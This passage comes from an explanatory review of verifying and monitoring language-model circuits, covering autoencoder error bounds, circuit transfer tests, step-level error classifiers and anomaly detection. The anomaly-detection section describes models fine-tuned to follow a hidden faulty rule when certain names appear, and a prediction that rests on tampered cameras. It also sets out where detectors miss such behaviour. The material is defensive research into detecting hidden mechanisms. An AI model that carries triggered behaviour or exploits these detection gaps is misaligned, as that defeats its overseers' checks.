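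In the first layers of GPT-2, the gap was moderate. In one layer, the reconstruction was provably within 1 of the true vector in every coordinate, which is about how much rewording changed the model's own vectors. The gap grew in later layers. The search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the growth wasn't only due to a weak verifier. The researchers doubt that features in the later layers can be interpreted meaningfully.

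When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of possible errors, the verified bound fell by about 90%. The new autoencoder had an average of 14 features active at a time instead of 74, but it was slightly worse at reconstructing the original sentences.

Even so, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the top 20. A feature has this guarantee if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest value in the box. Retraining barely changed the result. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mostly to the model, because GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful replacement should change when the model's predictions change. The width of the box may contribute too, since even after retraining, more than 5,500 features could be active somewhere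 inside it.

A specification that requires certain features to be active would therefore have little support in this layer, even for sentences that mean the same thing. A specification of the answer alone might still hold if the gap were small enough. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* gives an exact condition for a model without a final normalisation. If every coordinate of the final vector can be off by at most ε, the model still prefers token y to token t as long as

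logit(y) − logit(t) > ε · Σⱼ |u_y,j − u_t,j|,

where u_y and u_t are the weights that turn the vector into the two logits. The sum runs over all 768 coordinates, so small errors accumulate here as well. For the verified quotation-mark circuit, the largest permissible ε was between 0.015 and 0.036, depending on the prompt. After retraining, the verified error of GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 was still about 50 for a typical sentence and much higher for some. These figures come from different models and different layers, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is more than a thousandfold.

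Ladner and Althoff's results also apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, they propose proving that the possible outputs of each layer fit inside the box that the proof for the next layer assumes. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes would have to be about five times larger, and larger boxes give looser bounds. They hope to close this gap by improving the verifiers and retraining the model to be less sensitive to rewording.

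### Proofs over limited sets of inputs

The case for combining interpretability with formal proofs rests on an analogy with debugging software. Engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that one of its routines never writes outside its own memory, or that a repair leaves the routine's other results unchanged. The equivalent for a language model would be proving that a circuit never produces a certain token on any query in a stated set, or that a repair removes an error without causing another one in that set. Testing a sample of queries can't establish either claim, because both cover every query in the set.

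This case doesn't require proving that a model is harmless in general, which would take a precise definition of harm and a proof about every possible text. The explanation doesn't have to be unique either, as long as the proof covers any route that bypasses the circuit.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable circuit discovery both still work only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. This limit is the main argument against relying on this approach soon. Attention causes much of the scaling difficulty because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and simple ranges give loose bounds on such products.

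*Towards Verifiable Transformers* began with a plan to find a circuit in an existing model and verify it. For quotation marks, a 17-edge circuit failed on one of 512 new prompts. For brackets, the only circuit that passed on all 512 had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it left out almost nothing. Both tasks call for the same procedure, finding the opening symbol and supplying its partner, so the difference must come from how the model learned them.

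The researcher therefore built the mechanism into the model instead, replacing the selected heads with programs. This removed the products from attention, and all the checks for 1,280 prompts then took 67 seconds. The original method took about eight minutes just to translate one prompt into a form the solver could handle. However, the original model had another way to reach the answer, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both selected heads switched off. The proof that each edge is necessary therefore applies only within the three-edge circuit.

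The faster method still handles the prompts one at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the number of prompts. Running the model would have been enough to compare answers on 1,280 prompts, as the paper acknowledges. The proof adds certainty about continuous changes to the final vector, which can't be checked one by one. A proof for all sentences of a certain form would need an argument like the one for Max-of-K, which uses an understanding of the mechanism to cover many cases by checking a few. Gross and colleagues have shown that such arguments work for a one-layer transformer, but their results suggest that errors will accumulate quickly with more layers.

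## Whether a specification holds for new queries and new model versions

Before relying on a specification for a new query, users have to check that the query meets the specification's input condition. If the query follows a known template, a short program can check this from the text. Few real queries follow a template, so researchers have also tested in advance how well a circuit still describes the model when the wording changes. Others examine the model's internal values while it answers to check whether it is using the expected mechanism.

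### An old circuit on changed sentences

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) made IOI harder by mentioning Mary more often. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John hands something over, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The three-step algorithm should fail on both, as with the extra sentence that Wang and colleagues tried. The team ran GPT-2 small and the original 26-head circuit on 200 sentences of each kind, then traced a new circuit for each variant. The table gives the average logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

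| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Newly traced circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's preference for the right name weakens with each extra mention, but the original circuit's preference stays strong. With three mentions, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.59. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's only path into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John". The new sentences also repeat "Mary", but the averages erase that signal, so the circuit avoids "John" every time. In the full model, both signals get through and compete.

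To test whether the specification holds for new queries, the circuit's output has to be compared with the model's own output on those queries. Checking only whether the circuit still gave right answers would have wrongly suggested that the specification covers the longer sentences.

The new circuits use the same 26 heads. Each extra mention of Mary adds 10 edges to the original 110, which repeat the old connections at a new position. A program that treats position as a variable could cover all three kinds of sentence with the single rule that the heads flag any repeated name. It would still need a rule for choosing between the names when the heads flag both. Nainani and colleagues found part of the explanation in a previous-token head in layer 2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. The model also did better when Mary came first. They left the rest of the mechanism to future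 work, so the description is incomplete, although the heads and connections carry over to the new sentences.

### Hidden exceptions within the same task

A circuit can describe a query badly even when the query fits the template. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such queries in three published circuits. Two were the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and the third was from a small attention-only model that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, the paper combined 1,000 queries with 1,000 replacement queries, which supplied the values for everything outside the circuit, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

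| Circuit | Average divergence | 99% of pairs fall below | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for IOI often involved a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suspect that components outside the circuit, inactive in most sentences, become active in romantic ones. An input condition that specifies only "an object" would not capture this difference. For Greater-Than, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

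The test is stricter than the one these circuits originally had to pass. It compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas the IOI circuit was meant to explain the choice between two names. It also allows replacement queries with a different place and object. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python task came from the same replacement query, which contained a parameter called "file" that the circuit then predicted, so these failures reflect the replacement values more than the query being tested.

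uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many random queries it takes to limit such disagreements. Suppose someone wants a value that the divergence stays below for 99% of queries. They can test 1,049 queries and take the value that 99.5% of the sample falls below, which is high enough with 95% confidence. Covering 99.9% of queries with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236. The limit leaves out the remaining queries, and it applies only to new ones drawn in the same way. The IOI dataset here had eight possible objects, so even a very large sample would tell us little about a ninth.

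### From symbols to sentences

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a more demanding transfer test. They asked whether the attention heads they had selected in Pythia-410M with sequences of two symbols also matter when the model weighs evidence in ordinary language.

Each new query contains 16 short reports about two opposite states, such as open and closed, and asks whether more of them support one state than the other. Some reports are negated, so "the item is not closed" supports "open". The totals of each word are balanced, so counting words can't give the answer. The model answered 77.2% of these questions correctly.

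| Eight heads ablated | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Selected on ordinary-language queries | 15.2 |
| Selected only on symbol sequences with yes/no answers | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

The heads found with symbols also matter for the sentences, but they account for only about half of the effect. Li and colleagues can't tell whether these heads process the evidence or only help to write "yes" or "no", which both tasks require. Other results in the paper make the second possibility hard to dismiss. When Li and colleagues kept a set of heads fixed and changed the two answer words, only 6% of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer pair met their thresholds for both ablation and patching. Changing the order of the symbols could also break the transfer, and for some pairs of orderings, patching the selected heads reproduced the effect worse than making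 no change to the model.

This means a specification's list of components can help researchers find the mechanism behind a new kind of query, but they still need to trace and test the mechanism on those queries.

### Circuit stability

These tests all start from one circuit. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) instead measures how much a model's circuit changes across the parts of a task, and asks whether this change predicts where the model will fail.

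Sun doesn't sort edges into those inside and outside a circuit. A soft circuit gives every edge e a score,

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures performance and the average runs over the queries of a task. The task is then split into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in a sum, and each subtask s gets its own soft circuit cₛ. To compare two of them, Sun uses Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if both rank the edges in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if

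E[ρ(cₛ, cₛ′)] > ε

for every way of splitting the task that the researcher considers, with s and s′ drawn at random according to how common they are. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their ρ is at least α.

Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B and sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. With α at 0.4, all 64 belonged to one group, so some parts of the model matter for addition in general. At 0.6, they separated into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order shouldn't matter. The model was generally more accurate with the longer number first, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 points.

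A specification for "addition" based on one of these groups would probably be wrong about another. Within a group, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer, and the decline almost perfectly matched a simple curve based on errors compounding with each digit. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only about eight points, so the close fit is weaker support than it seems.

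High stability isn't always desirable. Sun tested Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not" and truth values, parentheses never change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so the circuits should differ. They did, and adding parentheses reduced accuracy less. Interpreting a stability score therefore requires knowing which queries should be solved with the same steps.

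A low score isn't conclusive either, because it comes from ranking about 79,000 edges in Gemma, most of which presumably matter very little, and because different edges can carry out the same algorithm. Sun accepts this but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms is needlessly complex and so likely to generalise less well. The interchangeable copying circuits in the Pythia models are a reason for caution here.

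Sun also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The models judged statements about sport, such as one in which a footballer scores a touchdown. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the prompting improved accuracy and made the soft circuits from five random parts of the dataset significantly more alike. Sun points out that the random parts aren't real subtasks, so this shows that the estimated circuit varies less from sample to sample. If this is because the model reuses the same components for each small step, single steps may be easier to specify than whole answers.

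de Varda and colleagues move from subtasks to single queries. Their score for how strongly a query engages the digit circuit predicted errors in spelled-out sums at least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. It worked only if they had traced the circuit on sums that the model could solve. A reference circuit from queries the model gets wrong was no guide to other formats.

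### Checking each reasoning step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to recognise errors from the shape of the computation. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), examines one written step of reasoning at a time:

1. Replace the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders.
2. Build an attribution graph for the step and keep the parts that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.
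3. Reduce the graph to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features, how strongly they respond, in which layers they occur, and how densely they are connected.
4. Give the list to a classifier that has learned from labelled steps which measurements go with errors.

The team tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A program could label every step in the first two datasets. For GSM8K, a larger language model labelled the steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of the labels.

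The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the AUROC of the best of ten simpler methods. In each case, the best one used only the model's output scores.

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best simpler method |
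|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

CRV outperforms the simpler methods when its training data include the kind of problem it is tested on. Otherwise it often does worse than they do, and in two cases worse than guessing. A classifier like this could therefore help with queries from a family that someone has already studied, but it offers little protection on queries outside that family.

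Even the 0.92 for arithmetic is far from a guarantee. When the classifier is set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the right ones. If 1% of steps are wrong, CRV would catch 95 of the 100 errors in 10,000 steps but also raise about 3,670 false alarms, so only one flag in 40 would be a real error.

The measurements may be better used in a cautious check. When Zhao and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the wrong steps were mixed with right ones, but one region contained only right steps. The check could accept steps from that region and treat all others as uncovered. It would leave out many correct steps, but that is acceptable for a specification because wrongly accepting a query is the worse mistake. A separate test would be needed to show whether the region stays free of errors on new data.

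Some of the measurements seem to reflect causes of the model's errors. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 14 but then multiplied it by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Both are selected examples from a model whose MLP blocks were replaced with transcoders. The researchers also consider CRV too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier.

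### Flagging an unusual mechanism

Unlike CRV, which needs examples of errors to learn from, mechanistic anomaly detection needs only trusted examples. It flags any output that the model seems to produce differently from those examples.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has computed internally but that its output leaves out. In the post's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. A prediction that the diamond will stay in view is reassuring if it is based on the diamond staying there, but alarming if it is based on someone tampering with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so only the reason behind the prediction can distinguish them.

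The proposal is to find an explanation for why the predictions show the diamond on trusted data, where nobody has tampered with anything, and then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on a new input. People don't have to understand the explanation, but it must be precise enough for a computer to apply.

Nobody has a general definition of such an explanation. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) connects the problem to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper he co-wrote about making heuristic mathematical reasoning precise. The hope is that this would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. A later ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the organization's plan. For a narrow task, an extracted algorithm could perhaps serve as the explanation.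 A query would count as covered if the algorithm's steps, applied to that query, account for the model's answer.

The experiments so far use simpler statistics. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer as well as they can when a question mentions a name from one list, which includes Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions a name from another list, which includes Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names that were not in the detectors' training data.

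A typical detector records the model's internal vectors h on the trusted questions, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new query by its Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This distance is large if the new vector differs from the mean along a direction where the trusted vectors hardly vary. Other detectors used features from sparse autoencoders or the estimated effects of ablating attention heads.

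The best average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Both came from detectors that could also use the unlabeled test questions to learn what was unusual about them. Detectors with only the trusted examples, which is all they would have for the first unusual query after release, did modestly worse. No detector worked well for every model and task. Arithmetic was generally the easiest task. On the other tasks, detectors for Llama averaged below 0.8, often close to chance.

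The best detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer as on other questions. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on the rest. This is encouraging because checking answers alone cannot separate the two mechanisms when the faulty rule gives the right answer.

A detector may respond to something other than the mechanism. In the original version of the dataset, every normal question mentioned Alice and every unusual one mentioned Bob, so a detector could tell them apart by the name alone. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks and much harder on some. In real use, a new topic or style could likewise trigger an alarm even though the model is using its usual mechanism. Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes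 uses need better detectors and tests.

Geng and colleagues verified neuron patterns for image classifiers. An anomaly score comes with no such proof, but it works on models far too large for current verifiers.

### What survives a change of model

Developers often retrain or replace models, and every update changes the weights that the specification describes. The evidence suggests that algorithms survive these changes better than particular components do.

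*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of several sizes through training. A step could move from one attention head to another while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and small and large models used similar algorithms. The high Congruity scores between Pythia models on IOI are consistent with this. Further training could therefore make a structural specification that names head 9 in layer 9 false, even if the algorithmic specification remains true.

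Fine-tuning often builds on mechanisms a model already has. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a case study of how models keep track of the things a text describes. But fine-tuning can also add a mechanism. The quirky models often learned to answer questions correctly first, and only later to answer differently for Bob-like names. Rechecking the finished models with only Alice-like names would have revealed nothing wrong. Repeating the old test queries after an update can show that the old behaviour survives, but it can't rule out a new behaviour triggered by an untested cue.

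*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares separately trained models more directly. It extends the cross-layer transcoder so that one set of features describes two vision models. For each pair of models, the features that both use to recognise a class, typically a few hundred, preserved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both. The team also transferred a class from one model to another without training the receiving model.

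Shared features of this kind could let someone restate an old specification in terms that also apply to the new model, but they don't show whether it still holds. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but were part of only one model's circuit, so a feature can be present in the new model without playing the same role. These results also concern image classification, where the circuit produces a label rather than text.

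### What to recheck after an update

If a developer replaces the model behind the IOI specification with a newer version, some of the earlier work is still a useful starting point, but each part of the specification needs a different check.

| Part of the specification | What may carry over | What someone has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition | The rules about the text | Check that the new model splits the names into tokens as before, and look for new errors among the queries covered |
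| Output condition | The requirement, since it comes from English usage | Run the new model on the queries, including some with unfamiliar cues, or repeat the proof |
| Structural clause | The list of heads, as a first guess, if the architecture is the same | Recompute the replacement averages, repeat the ablations, and search for important heads outside the list |
| Algorithmic clause | The proposed steps | Locate the variables in the new model and repeat the interchange interventions |
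| Features from a replacement network | Possibly the features themselves | Measure how closely they reproduce the new model's internal vectors |
| Run-time detector | The scoring method | Record new trusted examples and set a new threshold |

Some proofs are easier to redo for a new model version than others. A proof that a verifier found by searching one network's weights applies only to those weights, so a new version requires a new search. With the compact proofs for Max-of-K, only the program that computes the bound has to run again, because the rest of the proof holds for every model of the same design. If the new version worked differently, the program would still return a valid bound, but probably a much lower one. That drop would be a sign to the developer that the old explanation no longer fits.
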